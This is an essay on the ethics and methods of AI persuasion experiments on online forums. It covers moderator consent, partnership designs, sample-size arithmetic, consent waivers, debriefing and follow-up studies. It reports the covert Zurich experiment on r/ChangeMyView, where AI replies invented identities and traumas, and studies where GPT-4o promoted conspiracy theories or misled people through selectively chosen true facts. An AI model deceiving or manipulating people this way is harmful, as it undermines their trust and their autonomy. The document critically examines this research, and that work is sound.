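The CMV Mod Team wrote that they would have declined the Zurich experiment if the researchers had asked. They also wanted the university to require explicit permission from moderators before any study involving active interaction with users. In its reply, the ethics commission promised only "coordination with communities prior to experimental studies", which researchers could satisfy by telling moderators their plans and going ahead even if the moderators objected.

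Asking would not have rescued the Zurich design, because the moderators objected to more than the lack of a request. One of them told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers, especially those who approach it beforehand, but that it cannot accept researchers "actively manipulating members of the subreddit". (A subreddit is one of Reddit's forums.)

The moderators also argued that such experiments affect whole communities as well as individuals. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, similarly asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking with bots. A loss of trust affects every member, including those who never received an AI reply, so individual consent is not enough on a public forum. If 200 members agree to receive hidden AI replies, everyone else who opens those threads reads them too.

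Konstan, Terveen, Yarosh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Individual*, held nine workshops with four communities: Wikipedia, the history forum r/AskHistorians, the addiction-recovery site InTheRooms and the health site CaringBridge. They concluded that researchers should justify their methods and results in terms of the community's purpose. Their framework sets out four functions for researchers and communities: teaching researchers the community's norms, overseeing research that comes near the community's limits, returning something of value to members, and sustaining volunteers' time and goodwill.

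### Who can speak for a forum of millions

*The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) explains that a subreddit's founder and the volunteer moderators they appoint do most of its governing. Members usually have no vote, so moderators may not know what members want.

*Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, by Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, reports a survey of 798 of the forum's users. Support was high for the rules but low for the way moderators applied them. The estimated correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule. The moderators therefore probably speak for most members when they enforce the rule against undisclosed AI. Admitting a particular study is a judgement about a single case, so the survey gives less reason to assume that members agree with it.

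Moderators also disagree with each other. In *The Gray Area*, Zihayat and Samory analysed 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 subreddits and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. A researcher should therefore ask the whole moderation team for a written decision and not rely on a friendly reply from one moderator.

Moderators can refuse a study for the whole forum, since they decide what may appear there. But they cannot consent on a member's behalf to an AI system trying to change that member's mind. Their permission allows researchers to enter the forum and ask members to take part.

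A vote among members helps, but it can't show that everyone agrees to take part. If 2,000 people vote on a forum of almost four million, they are about 0.05% of the members, and probably the most active ones. If 80% of them vote yes, 400 people have said no, and the researchers should leave their posts out of the experiment. A vote is more useful for finding objections the team hadn't thought of and for checking whether the moderators have misjudged their members.

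### How a partnership experiment works

J. Nathan Matias developed the best-known method for such partnerships during his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His software, CivilServant, runs experiments on behalf of a forum's moderators. Citizens and Technology Lab's *CivilServant* (2025) describes how it works, and reports that the system has supported research almost continuously for nearly a decade. A persuasion study on the same model would have five steps:

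1. The researchers and moderators agree on a question that both want answered, the outcome they will measure and the conditions under which the moderators can stop the experiment.
2. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and the team publishes the protocol on the forum, with its method of analysis.
3. Members comment or vote, and the team changes the plan or drops it.
4. The moderators give an automated account the permissions it needs. The software checks the forum at regular intervals, assigns each new post to a group and carries out the intervention.
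5. The researchers analyse the results and report them to the community, which can argue with them.

The third step matters more for persuasion than for most questions CivilServant has tested, because changing people's opinions has higher stakes than changing how a forum displays its rules. For the fourth step, CivilServant uses block randomisation. Of every ten new posts, for example, the software assigns five to each group in random order. This keeps the groups equal in size and prevents either from getting most of its posts from a week with unusual news.

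*CivilServant* (2018), the paper that introduced the software, followed two such experiments through their public debriefings on Reddit. The results informed moderators' practices and community policies, and other communities and platforms repeated the experiments.

### Posted rules on r/science

In September 2016, Matias and the moderators of r/science tested whether posting the forum's rules at the top of a discussion changes how newcomers behave. The forum had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. The experiment also measured how many comments newcomers wrote, which bears on some people's worry that strict rules discourage participation. Matias (2016) reports in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* that software posted the rules in a randomly chosen share of 2,190 discussions over 29 days. Newcomers wrote 18,264 of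 the 62,457 comments.

Discussions with posted rules received 70% more newcomer comments on average, and a newcomer's comment was 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules. Even with this better behavior, the increase in comments could leave moderators with more to remove. In the previous month, they had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. At that rate, 100 newcomer comments without posted rules would lead to 52 removals. With the rules posted, the same discussions would receive 170 newcomer comments, and moderators would remove 44% of them, or about 75.

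The moderators changed the forum's code so that they could not see which discussions displayed the rules. Otherwise their expectations could have influenced removals, the outcome being measured. This would be harder to do in a persuasion study, because moderators would see that a reply was labelled as AI and might judge it more strictly. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the poster's private answer as the main outcome.

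The moderators and MIT's ethics board approved the experiment, and Matias debriefed the community afterwards. First-time commenters almost certainly had not agreed to it beforehand. Proceeding without their consent is defensible for a notice that displays a forum's existing rules, which any member could have read, but it would not be for an argument intended to change someone's politics.

Matias also points out that his software could observe only people who commented. The posted rules may have made the same people behave better or attracted different people. A forum experiment on persuasion has a similar weakness if it counts only the posters who come back to reply.

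A real platform can also change during a study. In a later experiment on r/worldnews, CivilServant (2017) measured whether comments included links to further evidence and how highly Reddit ranked each post. Reddit changed how it reported scores during the experiment. The team had also collected only the top 100 posts, so it used each post's score after 24 hours instead of its highest rank.

### An AI account that everyone can recognise

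Reddit communities have worked with at least one openly automated account, CivilServantBot, which CivilServant used to post notices. A team could have a similar account post arguments, labeled so that every reader knows what it is. Reddit's March 2026 policy of labeling permitted automated accounts makes this easier to arrange.

With the label, the experiment would follow r/ChangeMyView's rule, which bans only undisclosed AI, but the moderators might still object. They call the forum "a decidedly human space" and say people do not come there to discuss their views with AI. A forum about technology, or one whose members already use chatbots, might be more willing to allow the experiment.

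If a forum agrees to the experiment, the researchers can also ask individual posters for consent. Each new poster sees an invitation to join. The software randomly assigns the posts of those who accept to receive a reply from the labelled AI, a skilled human writer, or nobody connected with the study. Posters who decline or ignore the invitation receive no replies from the study.

Recruiting enough consenting posters takes time. r/ChangeMyView gained roughly 640 threads a month in the period that Tan and colleagues' archive covers. If one poster in five joined, the study would gain about 130 posts a month. Distinguishing a delta rate of 3% from one of 6% takes about 745 posts per group, so comparing two groups would take nearly a year. The study would be shorter if the forum has grown since then, or if it measured attitudes on a scale and adjusted for each poster's earlier answer.

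Hiding the AI label is harder on a public forum because other readers of the thread haven't agreed to take part, even if the poster has agreed not to know which replies come from AI. Researchers who want partial blinding on a live platform need a way to show the AI's reply only to the person who consented.

### Opt-in experiments on live platforms

One option is a browser extension like the one in the study by Mao and colleagues, which changes the site only for the participant. Researchers can ask for consent when participants install it, but the sample will include only people willing to do so. Extensions can also stop working when the site changes its design.

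Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, allows a more thorough version. It keeps accounts, posts and contacts separate from the app that displays them, so anyone can publish an alternative app, and users can switch to it without losing their followers. Independent developers can also run feeds, which choose and rank posts, and labelling services, which attach warnings to posts. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe how to use these features to run an experiment on misinformation warnings, but they have not carried it out.

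In the blueprint, the researchers alter a copy of Bluesky's public code so that the app shows warnings to one group and hides them from another. Participants read an information sheet, give consent, answer a questionnaire and install the app, then use Bluesky as usual. The app records how long they look at each post, how they scroll and what they click. Afterwards, the researchers debrief them.

The blueprint also protects people who never joined. If a participant tries to repost misinformation, the app only simulates the repost, so nobody else sees it. The app also hides participants' new posts from anyone outside the study.

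A persuasion team could use such an app to show an AI-written reply beneath a participant's own post. Outsiders would not see the reply, and the participant would have agreed beforehand that some replies may come from AI. But hiding the post itself, as the blueprint does, would stop real people from replying and so remove the competition that makes a forum different from a private chat. To preserve that competition, the team could publish the post normally and keep only the AI's reply, and the participant's answers to it, inside the app. An outsider might still be puzzled by a later public comment that refers to an argument only the participant can see.

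The app's records of reading time would let the researchers measure how many participants ignore the reply when nobody pays them to read it, which is hard to learn from paid studies. However, the team has to maintain its own version of the app, replace Bluesky's branding and reporting systems, and keep its servers secure. Recruiting only existing Bluesky users limits the sample, but newcomers behave less naturally, and some will give up when they have to create an account.

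Reddit does not let researchers replace its components in this way, but they can create their own subreddits. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, researchers set up six for political discussion and recruited participants through Reddit advertisements that led to a survey. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the subreddits. Members of two subreddits were paid to take part, two had moderation that emphasised civility, and two were controls. Discussion lasted four weeks, with a survey at the end of each week. Researchers studying persuasion could do the same without an existing community's permission, because the new subreddits' only members would be people who had signed up.

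### The cost of randomising whole communities

Some treatments, such as a rule that admits labelled AI accounts, apply to a whole forum. In other cases, members read so many of each other's threads that a reply meant for one person also affects others. In both situations, researchers have to assign entire communities to the treatment or the control group, which requires a much larger sample.

Posts in the same community resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of all the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between communities. Even when ρ is only 0.02, community averages on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 27 points have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, which is larger than many of the effects researchers want to detect.

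If each community supplies m posts, the required sample grows by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m - 1) × ρ

With 200 posts in each community and ρ = 0.02, this is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or 4.98. The sample must be about five times as large, and 200 posts from one community provide about as much information as 40 independent ones. The table applies the formula to the 745 posts per group needed to distinguish a 3% delta rate from a 6% one.

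| Posts per community | Design effect | Posts per group | Communities per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.38 | 1,028 | 52 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 1,475 | 30 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 3,710 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 20.98 | 15,630 | 16 |

Collecting more posts from each community soon stops helping, because one community never provides more information than 50 independent posts (1 ÷ 0.02). The study therefore needs at least 15 communities per group, however many posts each one supplies. These figures are slightly too low when there are few communities, because the formula assumes that researchers know exactly how much communities differ.

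Randomising whole forums also means asking more moderators for permission. With 200 posts from each forum, researchers need eight forums if they randomise posts within forums and 38 if they randomise whole forums. If one moderation team in four agrees, they would have to approach 32 forums in the first case and 152 in the second. Researchers should therefore randomise within forums unless the treatment makes that impossible. Before deciding, they can estimate ρ from archived posts, since 0.02 is only an illustration. If ρ were 0.005, the design effect with 200 posts per forum would be about 2.

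The six political subreddits show the same limit. Random assignment made their members similar on average at the start, but discussions then develop differently. With two subreddits per condition, it is hard to separate the effect of payment or moderation from the influence of one unusually active member.

Keeping communities separate may be easier than it sounds. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports a 63-day experiment with 97,616 users on 33 subreddits, in which 97% of users' later posts were in the subreddit where they had entered the study.

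### What if the willing communities are unusual?

Forums that agree to a persuasion experiment may be more curious about AI than others, or better run. In the Post Guidance experiment, the subreddits either enrolled themselves or accepted an invitation from Reddit employees. Researchers cannot remove this selection bias, but they can show how serious it is likely to be by publishing the number of forums they approached and comparing those that agreed with those that refused on size, subject, the rate of deleted posts and other public features. If the AI's effect varies little among participating forums that differ on these features, there is less reason to expect a very different result elsewhere.

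In *Reddit Mods*, CivilServant similarly asks more subreddits to repeat its studies, because their cultures vary and results from one may not hold in others. The Zurich team's covert experiment has the same problem, since it tested persuasion mainly on one forum, whose posters had asked people to argue with them.

### Notice and refusal

Members who have read an announcement may look for AI in every reply, award fewer deltas or stop posting. A team can measure some of these changes by comparing the forum before and after the announcement. If 30% of posters normally give a delta, the team needs about 1,250 posts from each period to detect a fall to 25%, and the earlier posts are already in the archive. Other events could also change how members behave, so the team should follow a similar forum that received no announcement.

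This comparison shows whether the announcement changed the forum's general behaviour, but not whether it changed how posters responded to the AI, because no AI replies appeared before the announcement. Members think about the study less if researchers announce a long period, such as six months, and start the replies at a random point within it.

Researchers may also hope that few people will notice the announcement. The fewer who do, the less it changes behaviour, but the less it counts as having asked the community. Individual invitations solve this problem, because people receive replies from the study only after seeing an invitation. However, every participant then knows about the experiment, which covert testers wanted to avoid.

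A refusal does end that study on that forum, as covert testers also object, but asking permission means something only if moderators can refuse. Moderators who refuse a covert design may accept another. Those of r/ChangeMyView have worked with more than a dozen research teams, and the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), notes that Reddit communities have long had partnerships with scientists that benefit both sides.

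CivilServant's partners wanted to know how to run their forums better, and an AI that wins arguments does not help them do that. A persuasion team may therefore have to offer more than most research teams. It could also test something moderators need, such as how often members recognise AI-written replies or whether a warning helps them do so. If every forum still refuses, the researchers can invite people to their own subreddits, as the political discussion study did.

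The Coalition argues that companies use ethics scandals as an excuse to restrict independent research while continuing to experiment on their own users. A team that ignores a forum's refusal and deceives its members may therefore make it harder for other teams to get permission from any forum.

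## Telling people afterwards

Volunteers and forum members are in different positions when researchers tell them about a study afterwards, even if the wording is almost the same. Volunteers agreed to take part, and researchers can debrief them on the last page before payment. Forum members learn of the study and the deception at the same moment, long after they have moved on, and some may have left the site.

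*Honesty in Human Subject Research* repeats a list of four purposes for debriefing: removing false beliefs, relieving distress, justifying the deception to the people deceived, and letting them withdraw their data. A late disclosure can partly serve each purpose, but it cannot replace consent.

That limit matters less when researchers have only collected public posts. They can wait to analyse the posts until the people who wrote them have had a chance to object, which is fairly close to asking first. In an experiment, the person has already read the AI's argument, and deleting their data does not undo that.

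### When a committee may waive consent

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), at 45 CFR 46.116(f), a US ethics committee may waive informed consent if it finds and documents that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research with the identities removed;
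- the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will receive additional relevant information afterwards, "whenever appropriate".

Northeastern University's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023) says the last condition is meant to require debriefing in deception research. But a federal advisory committee's 2008 letter to HHS said only that ethics committees must consider debriefing in each case and may want it where researchers have hidden part of the study.

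The US rule did not apply to the Zurich experiment, but it is still a useful test of whether a covert persuasion study on a debate forum could be acceptable.

### Would a debate forum qualify?

The University of Zurich judged the risks minimal, and a defender would add that posters on r/ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments and that people read strangers' arguments online every day. But a moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated. The 2008 letter's standard for minimal risk is the daily life of the average person, not of the group under study, so a team cannot argue that this forum's members are used to fierce debate. The risk also depends on the subject and on what the AI writes. Changing someone's opinion of a film does little harm, but a reply could also talk someone out of a vaccination, or invent a rape to win a point.

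The Zurich researchers said their ethics committee had "acknowledged that prior consent was impractical". The 2008 letter partly supports them, since it accepts a waiver where revealing a study's purpose would bias people so much that the results would be meaningless. But it also says that the research itself, not just asking for consent, must be impracticable without a waiver, and that there should be a good reason for not using people who can consent. Cost, convenience and speed should not decide the matter.

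Under the letter's test, whether consent is practicable depends on the aims in the study's protocol, which creates a loophole. A team can write "people who do not know they are in a study" into its aim, which makes consent impossible by definition. But several designs with consent can test whether AI argues more persuasively than people do. A committee should therefore ask whether the research question needs secrecy before asking whether the design does.

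The condition on identifiable information may not apply to public posts. If it does, the generic arm of the Zurich experiment is evidence that the personalised arm did not meet it, because the generic arm tested AI persuasion without profiling anyone.

On rights and welfare, the letter suggests asking whether the people concerned would generally object if they knew. The forum's ban on undisclosed AI was a strong hint to the Zurich team that they would. But moderators write the rules, and many posters might not mind. A team can check by describing the design to a separate sample of the forum's users. If one in five objects, a test on 1,061 posts would use about 210 people against their wishes.

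In 2013 the same advisory committee sent HHS a proposed rewording that left out the condition on rights and welfare and named altered behaviour as a possible reason for a waiver. The Zurich design would have had a better chance of a waiver under that wording, but the 2019 text keeps the condition.

Under the 2019 text, the Zurich experiment fails the condition on rights and welfare, and its invented traumas probably take it beyond minimal risk. The researchers' main defence was the importance of the subject, which is not one of the five conditions. A test with honest AI replies on low-stakes subjects, without profiling and with the moderators' agreement, has a reasonable case for meeting them.

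### How the Zurich team disclosed its experiment

In March 2025 the team wrote to the forum's moderators as "part of a disclosure step" that its ethics committee had approved. According to the CMV Mod Team, the message explained the experiment, apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments, linked to a draft of the results and listed the accounts. The moderators told members about a month later, after complaining to the university and waiting for its answer. Their public post named 13 accounts that were still active and gave contact details for the researchers, the university and the moderators. They locked the AI comments but left them up so members could read them in context.

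The post does not mention any message from the researchers to the posters. Someone who received an AI reply in November 2024 might therefore have learned of it only five months later, by seeing the announcement and then searching their old threads for the 13 account names. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes the psychologists' ethics code, under which researchers should explain a deception preferably when each person's participation ends, and no later than the end of data collection.

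Several groups were unlikely to hear even then:

- The authors of the 583 posts that had disappeared could not find the AI's reply by rereading their threads. Some may have deleted a post because of that reply.
- The public list omitted the accounts that Reddit had removed. Reddit hid most of what those accounts wrote, but people may have read some comments before it acted.
- Jaidka and Ahmed's archive contains comments from five Reddit forums, and the announcement appeared on one.
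- Readers left no trace that the researchers could follow. If 100 people read each of the 1,061 threads, that makes about 106,000 readings, some of them of an invented life story.

The usual precedent is Facebook's emotional contagion study, a news feed experiment on hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom probably never found out they had been included. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, argued that the researchers could easily have sent everyone a standard debriefing by email or private message. Facebook had a working address for every participant. The Zurich team had only usernames, but Reddit also lets users send private messages.

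### A procedure for telling people

A team that has obtained a waiver should plan the disclosure before it sends its first reply, and agree with the platform on how to send the disclosure, since a new account that messages hundreds of strangers looks like spam. The disclosure has six parts.

1. **Individual notice.** Each poster gets a private message as soon as the team has recorded the outcome, although this may conflict with a plan to measure opinions again later. The team stores usernames when it posts the replies, so that it can still write to people who delete their threads.
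2. **A plain account.** The message says who ran the study, what they did, why they did not ask first, and what they inferred about the person.
3. **The AI text.** It links to or reproduces each AI reply that the person received, and corrects any false claims, including invented identities.
4. **Withdrawal.** It lists the data that the team holds and lets the person have them deleted, without giving a reason, until a stated date.
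5. **A contact.** It gives an address for the researchers and another for the ethics committee, because people may not want to complain to the team that deceived them.
6. **Notice to readers.** The team edits each AI reply to say that an AI system wrote it, and the moderators publish an announcement.

A message could read:

> On 14 March you posted on this forum about school uniforms. An AI system wrote one of the replies, which you can read below. We posted it as part of a university experiment on whether AI can change people's minds. We did not ask you first, because we thought that knowing would change how you responded. The reply falsely said that its author was a teacher. We hold a copy of your post, your answers to the reply and a record of whether you gave it a delta. We will delete them if you ask us to by 30 June. You can write to us, or to the ethics committee, which is independent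 of us.

The text fits on one screen. Anything longer, such as the full protocol, can go behind a link.

### What happens when researchers do this at scale

Researchers have built free software that automates most of this procedure. It messages every participant on Twitter or Reddit with a link to a page where they can log in to see what the study did, view their own data and opt out. Its developers tried it on two of their own studies. One counted public tweets by people who had received copyright notices, and MIT's ethics committee had waived consent for it on condition that the researchers debriefed people. The other sent a private message to newcomers on a feminist discussion forum, in an experiment that the forum's moderators had helped design.

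| | Twitter study, 2019 | Reddit study, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People the researchers tried to tell | 4,766 | 1,342 |
| People they managed to message | 3,631 | 1,177 |
| People who logged in to the page | 3 | 10 |
| People who withdrew their data | 1 | 3 |

Sending the messages was easy, but a quarter of the Twitter accounts and an eighth of the Reddit ones could no longer be reached, and hardly anyone who got a message logged in. Twitter may have filtered out some of the messages. On Reddit, another 22 people replied directly, some with thanks and some with abuse. Many of them were actually complaining about the forum's moderators. Both studies were low-risk, so people who learn that a machine lied to them might respond more often.

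Because so few people responded, the default largely determines how much data the researchers keep. If the Reddit researchers keep everyone's data unless told otherwise, they keep data from 1,174 of the 1,177 people. If they keep only the data of people who log in and do not object, they keep data from seven. We can't infer much from either number about what the people who didn't respond wanted, so silence after a disclosure cannot count as agreement. A fair compromise for a covert test is to delete everything that could identify a person and keep only their arm and outcome, which are also deleted if the person objects. Withdrawals at this rate would barely affect the results, but the team should still report how many there were in each arm.

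Disclosure does not seem to make studies run without consent more acceptable to people either. The political scientist Scott Desposato asked people to judge descriptions of such studies, and adding a debriefing did not significantly improve their judgments.

### Beliefs that survive a correction

Disclosure can also fail to undo an experiment's effect on people's opinions. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them made-up scores. Even after the researchers explained that they had fixed the scores in advance, students given high scores rated their own ability higher than students given low scores did. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers also described people's tendency to hold on to discredited beliefs, which psychologists call belief perseverance.

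*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* uses a version of another standard test. Participants read about an invented study and two invented firefighters, which suggested that people who take risks make better firefighters. The researchers then said they had made it all up. Earlier experiments had repeatedly found that opinions stay shifted after such a retraction. Teaching people about this bias and giving them arguments for the opposite view both reduced the problem.

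Unlike a made-up score, which is meaningless once its reader knows it is fake, an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. Someone who changed their mind about school uniforms because of a good argument has no reason to change it back on learning that an AI wrote the argument. A debriefing has to undo only the influence of invented facts, invented people, and the false impression that a fellow member had been convinced by experience.

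Later evidence on debriefing people about false facts is fairly encouraging. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, returned to 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs and false memories about the stories had declined, and small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. Forgetting could explain part of that, but not why participants were also less inclined to believe fake stories they had not seen before.

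Debriefing can weaken even false memories. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers had tried to convince people that they once got lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. About half believed it before the debriefing and fewer than one in ten afterwards, with little change three days later. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, a small study with doctored videos, found that debriefing removed the false beliefs but only part of the false memories, so people could still partly remember something they knew had not happened.

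Feelings and partisan opinions are harder to restore by debriefing. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, Miketta and Friese (2024) had people play an online ball game in which the other players left some of them out. Learning that the exclusion was staged did not repair the excluded players' mood. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* found that standard debriefings did not always work, especially on partisan material. A fuller correction combined with an affirming message brought people back to where they had started, though how long this lasted was not tested.

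### When the persuader was an AI

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a correction given after AI persuasion. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked with an AI system that argued for or against it. They knew they were talking with an AI, and the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against.

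Everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy then went through a two-stage correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points during the persuasion, fell by 15.4 after the correction and ended 3.2 points below where it started.

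This is the best evidence so far that researchers can reverse AI persuasion, but participants gave the third rating straight after the correction, so it doesn't show whether the reversal lasted through the following week. People who have just read that an AI misled them may also feel they ought to report less belief. After the correction, the researchers asked again only about the theory under discussion, although the first conversation had also raised trust in AI and belief in other conspiracy theories.

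The correction also went too far, leaving belief lower than it was before the conversation. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. Few people will mind that, since nine in ten of the theories were false. But if a correction after a conversation about rent control leaves support for it 5 points below where it began, the researchers have still shifted people's politics, in the other direction. On a contested question, a debriefing should rebut the false claims and supply what the AI left out, without arguing the opposite case.

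An AI can mislead people without saying anything false. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, partly by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. A debriefing that only corrected false claims would then have almost nothing to correct, so researchers have to tell participants which facts the AI chose and which it left out.

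A team can test its correction by asking participants for their opinion a third time. Assuming the standard deviation of 27 points and the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, the team needs about 570 people who have been through both the persuasion and the correction to detect an average shift of 2 points from their starting opinion.

Costello and colleagues could also make sure participants finished the correction before leaving. After a covert test, a correction works only on people who read it. Suppose an AI reply moves posters by 12 points and the correction fully reverses the shift in everyone who reads it. If 30% read the message, an average shift of 8.4 points remains. If people must log in to see the correction and only 1% do, as on Reddit in 2020, 11.9 points remain. The false claims and their corrections should therefore go in the first lines of the message.

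## Measuring whether the change lasts

Researchers who can contact their participants again can correct false claims and also ask for people's opinions a second time to find out whether the AI's effect lasted. People who consented to the first study can consent to this follow-up too. Covert testers can't easily follow up. A delta records a change of view at one moment, and a poster who returns to the old opinion a week later has no reason to say so on the forum. To find out, the researchers would have to contact the poster, which would reveal the experiment or require a second deception, such as an invitation to an apparently unrelated survey.

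### How to run a follow-up

The consent form should say when the researchers may contact participants again and that they can ignore the invitation. In *A social norms approach intervention to address misperceptions of anti-vaccine conspiracy beliefs*, a study of British parents that did not involve AI, 202 participants agreed to further contact, and 165 of them answered a questionnaire six weeks later. This 18% loss excludes anyone who refused further contact at the start. If a quarter of a sample refuses and 18% of the rest never reply, the follow-up covers about 62% of the original participants.

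*Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that follow-ups are rare. Two follow-ups, if a team can manage them, are much more informative than one because they show whether the effect fades steadily or quickly at first. Participants should answer the same questions on the same scale each time. If the outcome was an action, they should face the same decision again.

Researchers have to measure the control group again at follow-up. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) compared an AI system that corrected a misconception with textbook material and with a neutral AI, which served as the control. After two months, belief in the misconception had risen again by 6.0 points among people who had talked with the correcting AI. It had fallen by 9.8 points in the control group, although their conversations had not corrected it. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by 15.8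 points, and about 62% of that came from the control group. Without the control group's follow-up results, the study would have reported a loss of only 6 points.

Some of the control group's change may be due to which of its members returned. The three groups returned at similar rates at ten days, but at two months 80% of the control group returned, compared with 88% of those who had talked with the correcting AI and 92% of the textbook group. The researchers recalculated the result, assuming that the control group's missing members believed the misconception more strongly than their model had estimated. When they assumed a difference of 30 points, the control group's share of the shrinkage fell from 62% to 39%.

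Reweighting corrects for uneven return rates when the researcher knows which kinds of people are missing. Suppose the AI's effect after six months is 6 points among people under 40 and 1 point among older people, and each age group makes up half the sample. If 45% of the younger people and 90% of the older ones return, the average among those who answer is 2.7 points. Counting each younger person 2.22 times (1 ÷ 0.45) and each older person 1.11 times gives the correct average of 3.5 points. The weights should also account for factors besides age, including each person's starting opinion and how far the first conversation moved them, since people whom the AI annoyed may be less willing to return.

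If researchers don't know why people didn't return, they can calculate Lee bounds or count everyone who is missing as unmoved, as they would for people who leave during the first session. Counting people as unmoved pulls the estimated effect towards zero, which is cautious when the claim is that the AI had an effect, but not when the claim is that two conditions work equally well. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 47.5% of participants dropped out when the researchers presented the AI as a human expert, and 42.7% when they presented it as an AI. The researchers counted these people as unmoved to check their finding that the description made no significant difference. But if 45% of people count as unmoved, a real difference of 4 points would appear as 2.2.

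### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known follow-up found that the change in belief did not fade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, and participants knew they were talking with an AI. In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group that chatted about something neutral.

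The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months. Belief at two months differed from belief straight after the conversation by 0.03 points, with an interval from -2.2 to 2.3. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but the effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that they had all returned to their original belief. The conversation also weakened participants' belief in other conspiracy theories they had not discussed. For those theories, the gap between the two groups was 6.1 points straight afterwards and 5.3 points two months later.

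In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own.

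The researchers deposited corrected data on 29 September 2026. The public record, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), lists 748 participants in the first experiment, down from 774, and still reports that the effect was present after two months, but gives no corrected figure for persistence. The figures above come from the original article, so they are provisional.

### One month after a political conversation

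Changes in political opinion faded more. In the first experiment of *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the researchers surveyed UK participants again one month after their conversations with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, depending on which of the experiment's two sets of conversations they analyzed. To keep the comparison fair, they included only people who had answered both times.

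David Rand, who worked on both that study and the 2025 voter experiments, gave a higher figure for Britain in an AFP report carried by Vanguard. He said about half of the effect remained after a month there, and about a third in the United States. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, so a third would leave 1.3 points. Rand added that social scientists rarely find any effect a month later.

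The changes in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted longer because those beliefs depend on factual claims, and someone who has learned that a claim is false may not hear it again for months. People with opinions on taxes or candidates hear new arguments from the news, friends and campaigns every week. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both kinds of conversation with the same people.

### The follow-up after five to ten months

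In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford team invited back everyone their AI systems and human persuaders had tried to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that 2,782 people, about 69% of those who had taken part in the three attitude experiments, answered the original questions again. They typically did so ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third.

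| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at the follow-up | 95% interval at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | -1.1 to 1.9 |

Both columns of effects cover the same conversations. The AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, but these shares are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion fades more slowly. At the upper ends of the intervals, each kept about a quarter. People who had talked with the AI returned for the follow-up at a similar rate to those who had talked with human persuaders, and the AI's lead held when the researchers reweighted the sample and calculated bounds.

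The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up by publishing a plan before collecting the data, so they could have tried several analyses and reported the most interesting one. They limited this freedom by reusing the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments and changing only the outcome. Even so, an effect of 1.9 points with an interval starting at 0.4 is much weaker evidence than the original effect of 12.9 points.

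Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 percentage points to 1.4, with an interval from -2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of it remained.

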